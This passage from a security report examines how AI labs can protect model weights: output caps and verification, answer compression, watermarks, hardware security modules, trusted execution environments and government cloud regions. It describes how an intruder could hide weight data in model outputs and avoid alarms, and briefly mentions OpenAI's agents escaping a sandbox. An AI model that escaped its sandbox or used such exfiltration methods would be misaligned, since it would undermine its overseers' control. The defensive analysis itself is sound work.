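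Someone who has broken into the inference server may be close to reaching the log or the trusted server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the trusted server could sit almost entirely behind an air gap, since it doesn't have to keep up with customer requests. An air gap suits this server well because it holds another copy of the weights but only has to report a verdict, so a tiny output cap would be enough.

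Their experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation in which a smaller model drafts tokens. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which gives an intruder more ways to hide data in the output.

### Making the answers smaller

Greenblatt proposed compressing the answers so that the lab can lower the cap. A small language model can predict much of what a larger one will write. If the sender and receiver both run the same small model, likely words take up almost no space and only surprising ones take up much. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this approach can compress answers.

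| Method | Size compared with the original | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Small model predicts the text | 0.18 | Nothing |
| The same, with add-ons trained on particular topics | 0.09 to 0.10 | Nothing |
| Large model rewrites its answer briefly, then compresses it | 0.03 to 0.04 | The original wording and some explanation |
| Large model answers ten yes/no questions | 0.0006 to 0.004 | Often, the correct answer |

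The first two rows come from real conversations with chatbots. The rewriting figures come from competition mathematics, and other kinds of text may well compress differently. Picking the shortest answers didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, but the tests didn't measure whether those answers were clear or useful for learning.

The yes/no method works like the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and writes ten questions about its own solution. Claude Opus, a stronger model, answers yes or no, and Haiku tries again. The questions don't have to be sent, because Opus's side can run its own copy of Haiku and work out what it would ask, so only the ten answers leave, at one bit each.

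On easier tests, this fixed 23 to 72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. On harder tests, it fixed 7 to 38%. Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku fixed 19% by answering its own questions and 23% with Opus's help. On competition mathematics, it did slightly better answering its own questions. Opus could also see the correct answers when it replied, which it couldn't in real use.

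Rinberg's post says the method isn't ready for production. If it became reliable, a lab could keep its strongest model behind an extremely tight output cap and let a weaker model outside write the full answers. That would help only if the weaker model were safe to leave less protected.

Prediction-based compression is closer to practical use, but it is slow because a language model has to process every answer at both ends of the line. In *Waiting to Decompress*, Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues criticize its "painfully low inference speed" and recent papers that leave out running times. Borovica-Gajic and Kipf have since reported a nearly 19-fold speed-up over earlier work, but they still consider the computation these systems need the main bottleneck. A frontier lab could probably supply enough computing power, since the model in these tests had only seven billion weights.

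Reliability is a harder problem because both sides must calculate identical probabilities. The rounding differences that complicate verification can garble everything after the first mismatch. Sending the text in short blocks limits the damage, but Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues describe this as an open problem. A lab would need a reliable fix before serving millions of paying customers this way.

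### Marking the weights

A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. It can show where and when a theft happened, but it can't stop one. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, enough to record the time and the server. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training.

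They didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately, and heavy compression might also damage it. But the mark adds almost no overhead, and it could help a lab that finds its model running elsewhere identify which server to investigate.

Brown and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found that an attacker could largely undo the rearrangement, so the defence seems much less useful than the watermark.

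### The copying time for one model

Suppose a service sends out a terabyte of text a day from a one-terabyte model, and its output cap is just high enough to allow that. With RAND's discount, a thief needs to extract 100 gigabytes.

| Defence | Most a thief can take per day | Full weights | Compressed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Cap, with answers compressed without loss | 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 1 day |
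| Cap, with answers rewritten and compressed | 50 gigabytes | 20 days | 2 days |
| Verification, with a thief who avoids the alarm | 5 gigabytes | 200 days | 20 days |

Lossless compression of the answers almost exactly cancels the thief's compression of the weights, and the copying time goes back to one day.

The gains from compression and verification don't multiply, because they protect against different thieves. Verification limits what a thief can hide in each token, but lossless compression doesn't change the number of tokens, so a thief avoiding detection still gets five gigabytes a day. A thief who doesn't care about setting off alarms can ignore verification and send as much data as the cap allows.

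With both defences, the quiet theft takes 20 days and the open one a day. The open theft sets off every alarm the lab has, so a day should be enough time to stop it if the gateway cuts off the connection automatically. A day is far too short if the response takes as long as OpenAI's did in July.

Twenty days is still far short of the two years that would make a stolen model stale. At the same traffic, a model ten times as large would take 200 days to steal. The original model would take more than five years if the service had a hundredth of the users. For a lab's strongest model, limiting who can use it may therefore protect it more than any of these techniques.

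## Could weights be locked in hardware the way master encryption keys are?

A lab can protect a stored copy of its weights almost as well as it can protect a master key, but the hardware for protecting a copy in use is still incomplete. Output limits slow down a thief who can already read the weights on a server. Hardware protection would go further by keeping the weights unreadable even to an intruder who controlled the whole server.

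Organisations already protect their most sensitive cryptographic keys with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses the keys without revealing them. A computer sends the HSM some data, and the HSM returns a digital signature that proves the data is genuine. An intruder who takes over the computer can request signatures but can't copy the key.

### The key at the top of the internet's address system

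When a computer looks up a website's address, it can check the answer through a chain of digital signatures. The chain starts with one root key, which computers around the world are set up to trust. IANA, which manages the internet's central registries, sets the rules for guarding this key in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

The root key stays offline, in HSMs at guarded sites, and has essentially one job, which is to approve the keys that do the daily work. It does this at a ceremony held about once a quarter. Stackscale, a hosting company, says the ceremonies alternate between El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

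1. At least three of seven outside officers insert their smartcards to activate the HSM. None of them may be affiliated with the organisations that run the root.
2. Staff load a request that lists the daily keys for the next quarter.
3. Verisign, the company that holds the daily keys, confirms that the request matches the one it sent.
4. The HSM signs the request while auditors and cameras record everything. The officers have to stay for as long as the HSM is active.

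Verisign then signs the root's address data every day with a daily key, which also sits in an HSM (Wessels 2025, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*), so the more valuable root key can stay offline. Each of the root key's signatures lasts at most 21 days, so its approval of a compromised daily key soon expires if the operators stop renewing it.

IANA sets the PIN on every officer's smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it. This adds little risk, because the security comes from the guarded sites and from giving the cards to people who don't work together.

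The operators also keep encrypted backups of the root key. The key that unlocks the backups is split into seven shares, again held by outsiders, and any five can rebuild it. A thief would have to win over five people, while the operators can lose two shares and still recover. If couriers lose track of a backup while distributing a new key, the operators must treat the new key as compromised and never use it.

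If someone steals the root key, the operators can replace it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers theft and loss. Routine replacements are slow because computers everywhere have to be updated to trust the new key. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* sets out a plan to replace the key every three years and publish each new one about two years before its first use. The latest replacement, on 11 October 2026, went as planned but affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

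### Two failures

HSMs stop people from copying a key but not from misusing it. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity. They obtained at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google that somebody used against about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs. But at least some of those keys were left active with nobody watching so that software could use them automatically. The intruders controlled the computers that sent requests to the HSMs, so they could use the active keys without copying them. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. IANA prevents this kind of attack by requiring officers to stay while the HSM is active, and its policy treats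 undetected unauthorised use of the root key as no more acceptable than theft.

In the other failure, a key did get out. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations. The group took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but the company had stopped replacing keys of this type after the manual process contributed to an outage. A separate flaw let a key intended for consumer accounts also work on business and government ones. Microsoft has since moved its login-signing keys into HSMs.

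Microsoft could cancel the stolen key once it knew about the theft, which a lab can't do with stolen weights.

### How weights differ from a key

| | The internet's root key | A frontier model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 256 bytes | 2 terabytes, for a trillion weights at two bytes each |
| How often it is used | About four ceremonies a year | For every token the model writes |
| Where it is | HSMs at guarded sites | Thousands of chips, often in several data centres |
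| After a theft | The operators replace it | Nobody can recall the copy |
| After unauthorised use | Forgeries can deceive people anywhere | The lab can cut off the user |

The weights are nearly eight billion times the size of the key. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two terabytes of weights alone would fill at least 25 of them. A busy service needs many such groups. Locking up the weights therefore means building many vaults, each containing dozens of powerful chips that exchange data constantly.

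The system of root and daily keys doesn't carry over well to weights either. The root key can stay offline because a daily key signed with it can be used in its place, but signing other weights wouldn't make them give the same answers. The nearest equivalent would be a weaker model that handles most requests and calls the strongest one only occasionally.

Locked weights are safer than locked keys in one respect. An attacker can use a certificate or login forged with a locked key anywhere and do damage immediately, whereas an intruder who can only run a locked model has to run it on the lab's own chips.

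### RAND's proposed vault for weights

For SL5, RAND offers "HSM variants for ML" (its alternative B) as a substitute for keeping weights on a completely isolated network. These are devices similar to hardware security modules (HSMs) but built for machine learning. An ordinary HSM could hold the small key that decrypts the weights, but in RAND's version the weights themselves never leave the device in readable form.

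The device would only run the model and support limited fine-tuning. It would have no function for outputting the weights, and hardware, not just approved software, would enforce that restriction. RAND expects every production copy at SL5 to be kept in such a device, including copies on customers' premises. If the lab trains the model on an isolated network, it would load the weights into the device there, and the weights could not leave on any other storage device.

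RAND considers locking weights in hardware far more robust than its other approaches. Nobody could reach the weights except through a few predetermined functions, and staff would have fewer settings to get wrong. RAND cites the private keys of root certificate authorities as a precedent for protecting very sensitive data that a large service depends on. The precedent is good evidence that hardware can protect a small secret, but weaker evidence about scale, because root keys serve huge numbers of people only through other keys that do the daily work.

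In 2024 RAND knew of no device of this kind and listed several unsolved problems. A lab needs some way to copy weights to new devices when demand rises, but a thief would want to use the same method. The chips would also have to keep their weights synchronized during training. AI chips run hot and fail fairly often, and a sealed enclosure makes cooling and repairs harder.

The proposal also mistakenly asks for an enclosure that meets Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices. The standard, Cooper and Schaffer's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), defines only four levels. RAND probably meant Level 4, the highest.

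Even Level 4 might not be enough, since RAND doubts that meeting the standard is sufficient and recommends consulting national security agencies. For comparison, IANA accepts Level 3 for HSMs tested under the current standard but requires Level 4 for those tested under the previous one.

### What AI chips can do now

The closest available option is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that keeps data secret from the rest of the machine. The industry calls this approach confidential computing. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to serve a model this way.

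The method relies on attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running. A lab can then keep its weights encrypted everywhere else and release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes one version, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It works like this:

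1. The protected software starts up and asks a server called a key broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the running software. It signs a statement containing the fingerprint, the challenge and a temporary key for the reply.
3. The broker checks that the signature is genuine, that nobody has revoked the hardware's certificate, that the statement is new and that it meets the model owner's conditions.
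4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that running software can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Someone who steals the encrypted weights gets nothing useful, and neither does an administrator who copies the server's disk. A stolen password doesn't help much either, because the broker checks the machine and its software. The broker holds a valuable key, so a lab should keep that key in an HSM. Even then, the arrangement doesn't meet RAND's SL4 recommendation that the key be generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else.

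The protected area also has to include the AI chips, because they do the calculations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two main ways to include them. In the first, the chip has its own TEE and can receive the weights encrypted and decrypt them itself, while the server's main processor only passes along data it can't read. In some versions, the main processor also has a TEE and decrypts the weights before encrypting them again for the chip, so a flaw in either can expose them. The second is to attach a chip that lacks these features to the main processor's TEE.

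Their paper covers only inference and leaves out the security of the links between AI chips, which is a big omission for a model that needs at least 25 chips. In the conference talk *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan lists secure links among the things security experts still need to provide, along with better attestation, key management and memory protection.

OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But Pogorelec points out that the public demonstration runs on an ordinary computer with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the chip's cryptographic verification. They can help find bugs, but a lab would have to test its own hardware separately.

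### Gaps in the chips

Thiergart and colleagues set out what an AI chip would need at SL5 and find that current ones fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats the main processor also weakens the AI chip's protection. The SL5 draft calls for the AI chip to control its own memory and block the server from accessing it, even when the server's administrator requests access.

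Approved software can leak the weights as well. A chip may run only signed operations, each harmless alone, but an intruder who controls the server might combine them in a way that sends out data they shouldn't. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no defence against this. They suggest two remedies:

- The chip could check the whole sequence of operations against an approved list. A 2024 research design does this, and also removes the server's main processor from the parts that the lab has to trust.
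- The lab could merge the operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. This doesn't need the chipmaker's help, but it may be harder for the lab to build.

Both remedies suit a finished model better than they suit research, where the operations keep changing. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either would work for training, inference and interpretability.

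The draft also recommends encrypting the links between chips, holding each chip's keys in a separate secure component, and protecting the computing circuits and memory, as well as the keys, from tampering. A chip that detects tampering might erase its secrets. None of this helps if somebody alters the design before manufacture, so the draft recommends that chipmakers guard against that too.

Chip features take years to develop, and a lab can't add them afterwards. The draft lists whether suitable chips will be available in time as an open question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that without a change of course, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

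Labs also use several kinds of chip. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1. The post said that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, though that may have changed. If even one type of chip lacks protection, a thief can target the copy of the weights on that type.

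### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

In 2025 several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the TEEs in its main processor. Researchers in Belgium and the UK got past the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost about $50. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses to prove its identity.

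In October 2025, researchers from the same two universities and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which extended the result to newer Intel and AMD servers. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. They also showed that the weakness undermines NVIDIA's protection, because an attacker could make software appear to be running on a protected AI chip when it wasn't.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside what these products are designed to resist, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA said physical security around the machines reduces the risk. These replies are consistent with what the companies had always promised, but they mean that these products still do not meet RAND's SL4 condition of a TEE that resists physical attack.

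Losing an identity key is worse than losing one machine's data. As Pogorelec notes, a verifier can't tell whether a valid signature came from the hardware or from an attacker who has extracted the key. A thief could extract the identity key from a second-hand server, use it to impersonate a protected machine, and ask the broker for the key to the weights.

A lab can block that by having the broker refuse any machine that isn't on a list of the lab's own. The thief then has to tamper with a listed server inside a guarded data centre. The cost of the equipment hardly matters, because getting it into the building is much harder. RAND's SL4 rules on guards and personal devices would therefore do a lot to make up for the chips' weakness.

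Guards can't protect a model's weights from a customer who owns the building. OPAQUE designed the Weight Custody Manifest partly for AI labs whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. Such a customer, or an employee there, can work on the server for as long as they like. For now, a lab that would be seriously harmed by losing a model shouldn't install it on a customer's premises and rely on the TEE to protect it.

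### Stored, training and serving copies

The methods that protect root keys work best for stored copies of the weights. A hardware security module (HSM) is too slow to decrypt terabytes, so the weights are usually encrypted with a small data key, which the HSM then encrypts. Staff unlock the HSM only when they need the weights, with several keyholders present, and lock it afterwards. Unlike a signing key, the data key has to leave the HSM so that another machine can decrypt the weights. That machine should be a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a computer on an isolated network.

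Labs might reasonably copy the root key's rule requiring three of seven officers, but perhaps not its recovery shares. At SL5, RAND bans all backup methods for recovering a key, so losing a key means losing the data it encrypts. A lab can guard against that loss by keeping two encrypted copies under separate keys in separate places. With these measures, a thief who steals the disks gets no usable weights, and even an OC4 group would probably have a better chance attacking a copy in use.

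**Training copies** are the worst fit for hardware locking. The weights keep changing, engineers need to change the software, and the run has to save regular copies to recover from failures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the owner of a dangerous model may want its weights locked from the start of pretraining, so that even the owner can't read them directly. That is a sensible aim, but nobody has shown publicly that it works for a frontier training run. Most of the protection has to come from the network around the training cluster, with encrypted links and TEEs as an extra layer where the chips support them.

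**Serving copies** fall in between, and they are where a TEE adds the most protection. Their software changes less often than in research, only the answers need to leave the server, and the servers take requests from strangers. A well-configured TEE should prevent an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system, and most dishonest administrators, from reading the weights. Because the intruder couldn't read the weights, they also couldn't hide them in the answers.

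This would probably defeat most OC3 groups that reach an inference server. It would also force a leading state group to find a flaw in the protected software or get someone into the building. A lab should use it on every chip that offers it, even though the products don't yet meet SL4.

The lab should also keep its output limit on the cable, which doesn't depend on the chip. Code inside a TEE can have flaws, and even a chip that works perfectly will process requests from any authorized user.

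## Can an isolated government cloud region replace an air-gapped building?

An isolated government cloud region can replace the guarded data centre, but the lab still needs secure rooms for its own staff and must trust the company that runs the servers. The protections built into today's chips don't stop people who can physically handle the machine, and in a rented data centre those people work for the provider.

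A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as one unit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its first region for the US government in 2011. Cloud companies now sell several very different kinds of isolation under similar names.

### Three products with similar names

AWS GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified data. AWS keeps GovCloud physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. But customers reach GovCloud over the internet, and a server inside can send data out if the customer's settings allow it. The separation keeps other companies' work away from the weights, but it doesn't stop a thief from sending them out over the internet.

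A classified region has no connection to the internet, and agencies and contractors reach it from classified networks or over private lines. AWS has two Secret regions and two Top Secret regions (Nextgov/FCW, *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers*, 2025). Amazon describes its first Top Secret region, opened in 2014, as the first air-gapped commercial cloud. Strictly speaking, the region is partially isolated, because many customers' networks connect to it.

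Air-gapped cloud equipment consists of the provider's servers and cloud software, installed in the customer's own building. Google sells a version that never connects back to Google. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the biggest labs, has a related plan. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave will run its platform inside SCIFs, the sealed facilities where US agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. The defence contractor Leidos will handle accreditation and cyber operations.

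| | Government region (AWS GovCloud) | Classified region (AWS Secret) | Air-gapped equipment on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is cut off from | The provider's commercial cloud | The commercial cloud and the internet | Every outside network, including the provider's |
| Who runs it | The provider's screened staff | The provider's cleared staff | The customer, or a contractor it trusts |
| Who may use it | Vetted agencies and companies | Agencies and cleared contractors | Whoever the customer lets into the building |

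### What the customer still has to do

In either kind of region, the provider handles the buildings, guards, power, cooling and repairs, and the software that divides the machines among customers. The customer still decides who gets a login, what software runs, where data may go and who holds the encryption keys. A government region doesn't correct the customer's mistakes in any of these. OpenAI's agents could have escaped from a sandbox in GovCloud as they did in July, because the flaw was in a package server that OpenAI itself had installed.

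A classified region also requires a secure building at the customer's end. In 2026 AWS launched Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets cleared defence contractors run their own classified work in a Secret region. Contractors previously had to build and maintain costly sites for that work, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026).

Amazon says a customer can set up a new classified environment in days, while buying the hardware and fitting out a site takes months. The customer first needs approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees cleared contractors, and then a private line from its existing secure facility. The estimate of days therefore applies to a contractor that already has clearances and guarded rooms, and a lab starting from nothing would wait much longer.

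### Where RAND puts the cloud

RAND accepts standard cloud providers' data centres at SL1 and SL2. At SL3, RAND requires a lab that keeps weights in the cloud to use a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as GovCloud rather than ordinary AWS.

Two other SL3 rules are hard to apply in the cloud. RAND calls for the lab itself or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to guard the data centre, but in a cloud region the owner normally provides the guards. SL3 also bans third-party access to the weights, so a lab in GovCloud needs some reason to believe that the provider's staff can't read them. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) provide partial assurance of this.

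At SL4, the lab's hardware needs at least a room of its own, and third parties must never enter the protected setup. A standard cloud region can't easily offer this, because its technicians are third parties and need access to the machines to repair them. The lab would also have to install its own slow cable as the only connection out, and the provider normally controls the cables. RAND thinks a "boutique" service might meet these requirements, but the lab would then mostly be renting floor space and electricity.

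SL4 also calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's approval scheme for unclassified cloud services. Using a region that already has this approval saves a lab a lot of work.

SL5 requires the same protection as the most closely held Top Secret information, but a Top Secret region still wouldn't meet SL5 without the monthly output cap. Government accreditation mainly covers who may see the data and how well the operator protects it. Many agencies share a classified region and move large files in and out, so a cap low enough to protect weights would probably make the region useless to them.

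### The provider's own staff

The best-documented weakness of government clouds is the people who maintain them. In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department requires people who handle sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft got around this rule by using "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances.

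The engineer abroad described a job, such as updating a firewall or installing a fix, and the escort copied the engineer's commands and pasted them into the government system. Many escorts knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. The systems held the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

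Microsoft said its overseas staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained the escorts to protect data. According to a ProPublica follow-up, Microsoft also had an internal process called Lockbox for deciding whether a request was safe. A former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the programme argued that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk.

These safeguards would not reassure a lab much. The escort is in the same position as the compromised laptop in NCSC's browse-up problem, and the lab would learn of a theft of weights from an audit log only after it had happened.

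Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems within days of the first report. The Pentagon then banned its technology vendors from using China-based personnel (Nextgov/FCW, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025). But in August the department had said that escorted engineers from some other countries might still be an acceptable risk if they could only view the systems. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves civilian departments.

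The case is evidence of an exposure, but no theft through the escorts has become public. It is stronger evidence of weaknesses in accreditation. Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025 mentioned escorted access but omitted that the unscreened workers included foreigners abroad, ProPublica found. The department's IT agency accepted the plan. Microsoft itself hired and paid Kratos, the outside firm that assessed it for the government. A former Microsoft employee said the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos vehemently denies.

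A region's accreditation doesn't prove that only cleared experts work on the machines, so a lab should ask the provider who can run commands there, from which countries and on whose instructions. The answers may be hard to get, since AWS and Google declined to tell ProPublica on the record whether they used escorts.

### Are a cloud partner's employees insiders?

Labs face the same problem in commercial regions, where they serve most of their customers. In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy because of its cloud partners. The argument has four steps:

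1. Anthropic's policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, without exempting those of its partners.
2. Customers can use Claude in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres belonging to those companies.
3. A senior executive at one of the three could give a team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights.

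Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the policy didn't cover this scenario, because a May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

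Habryka objected that nearly every reader takes "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that under the wider reading, the promised protection would not cover threats from 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would expect that number to be 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support the wider reading.

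Karnofsky explained that the excluded group was meant to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Anthropic therefore promises to stop a partner's technician who can touch a server but has no such authority. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic is highly protected against such people, but wasn't familiar with all the details of how it had vetted the partners' controls. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be that well protected.

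One commenter defended the cloud companies, citing AWS's Nitro servers. AWS designed them for "zero operator access", meaning no AWS employee has a login or tool that can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that this doesn't protect a machine from someone who can take it apart, and that Anthropic's paper on confidential inference implies that current data centres fall short.

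Habryka seems right about physical access, given the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors. Those attacks didn't test Nitro, though, and a thief inside a cloud company would still have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues.

An executive ordering a theft is a less convincing scenario. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and a critic on Twitter replied that it would be a felony and that the company would lose far more than it could gain. A foreign intelligence service recruiting one technician seems a more realistic threat, and how "insider" is defined matters just as much in that case.

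Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the policy, but the exclusion was still in place in August 2026. A dedicated government region would reduce the number of provider employees near the machines, and screening would make each one harder for an attacker to recruit. The lab would still have to rely on the provider's word about who those employees are.

### What runs in classified regions in 2026

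Frontier models already run on US classified systems, so the arrangement clearly works for serving a model to cleared users. Until 2026 the Pentagon relied on only Anthropic's Claude there. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon refused them and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Pentagon official Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September, and that he expected to finish the move that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, the military's data and targeting system from Palantir, now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The intelligence agencies have had interruptions too. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June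 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

These models leave copies of their weights in places the lab doesn't control. A copy in a Secret region is probably better guarded than one in a commercial data centre, but the lab has to rely on the government and the cloud company to protect it, and may not be able to inspect it.

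Amazon also plans to invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, with construction starting in 2026. If each AI chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 650,000 chips. That would be enough for a very large training run if one user had all of them in one place. But the capacity will be split among the three kinds of region, in shares the announcement doesn't specify, and Amazon has more than 11,000 government agencies as customers.

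In June 2026 the NNSA (2026), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, also opened a cloud environment with AWS for secret nuclear weapons data. It will host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a government programme that applies AI to science.

How far the government versions lag depends on the product. In late June 2026, AWS's coding tool in GovCloud offered OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to an AWS (2026) newsletter. By early August, government users could get the newer GPT-5.6 through a version of ChatGPT that already had FedRAMP approval (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The military's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, got ChatGPT only on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

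Missing features seem to matter more than older models. One US official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents, connect other software or use the model inside an inbox. The estimate comes from one anonymous person using an unclassified system, and classified systems may be better or worse. A lab running its own model in a region would avoid some of these limits because it would bring its own tools.

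### When to rent and when to build

A government region is a better choice than a lab's own site when the lab has a small amount to protect or little experience of guarding data centres. A stored copy of the weights is the easiest case, because the provider's staff can steal only unreadable files if the lab keeps the decryption key elsewhere. A classified region is also the obvious place to serve a model to government users, who already work on those networks. Moving weights from an ordinary commercial region to GovCloud would be a modest improvement, as long as the lab adds its own limits on outgoing data.

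A large lab would do better to use its own enclave for training and research on its strongest models. There it can choose the guards, install the slow cable and decide which technicians come in, and it can add these measures one at a time.

A classified region can't serve a lab's public customers, because they can't reach it. Most of the lab's own work couldn't run there either. AWS offers Secret Cloud for Industry to cleared organisations for classified workloads, and a commercial model's weights aren't classified unless the government classifies them. If it did, researchers without a US security clearance, including most foreign nationals, would lose access to the model they were building. The lab would also depend on the government's goodwill, and the Pentagon took only months to remove Anthropic from most of its classified systems.

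If the lab keeps air-gapped equipment on its own site and its staff do the repairs, the provider's technicians don't need access to it. Software updates still come from the provider, and a malicious one could damage the system, but it would have no connection for sending the weights out. Of the three products, only this one can protect the weights as well as an air-gapped building, and it has to be installed in one to do so. The lab gets ready-made cloud software but still has to pay for the walls, guards and searches at the door.

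## How much working time and money does each option save?

Partial isolation saves a lab a lot of working time, because most of its staff never have to enter a secure room. The money it saves is small compared with what the lab spends on AI chips, because secure rooms are cheap by comparison. Governments publish figures for secure rooms and security clearances, but no frontier lab has published how much an air gap or any substitute for one slows its researchers, so estimates of lost time are rough.

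### What full isolation costs

Secure rooms like those US agencies use for classified work cost $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts large rooms at about $500 per square foot and small or complex ones often above $1,000.

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives an example of a 7,500-square-foot secure area in the US. Ordinary office space would cost $252 per square foot. Security adds $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security administration, which includes people who watch the builders. Radio shielding, which Thiergart and colleagues require at SL5, would raise the total extra cost from $429 to $631 per square foot. The whole area would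 then cost about $6.6 million in 2012 prices.

Office prices are a poor basis for a lab's budget because DoD (2026), the US Defense Department's building price guide, excludes the installation of intrusion detection, electronic security and cybersecurity from its standard costs.

At 150 square feet per person, USACE's example would hold 50 people, which is RAND's SL3 limit for staff working directly with the weights on an isolated network. At the same density, a lab that put 2,000 people behind an air gap would need 300,000 square feet, which would cost $150 million to $300 million at $500 to $1,000 per square foot.

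Someone also has to inspect the rooms. US officials spent more than $160 million overseeing about 12,500 cleared sites in fiscal 2025, according to k4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*. That is about $13,000 per site, not counting what the contractors spent. AFCEA, a defence industry association, complains that officials treat rules meant for weighing risk as a matter of pure compliance, which delays projects, adds cost and keeps smaller firms out. Thiergart and colleagues would let a lab's own security chief accredit its rooms, which would avoid the government's queue but remove an independent check.

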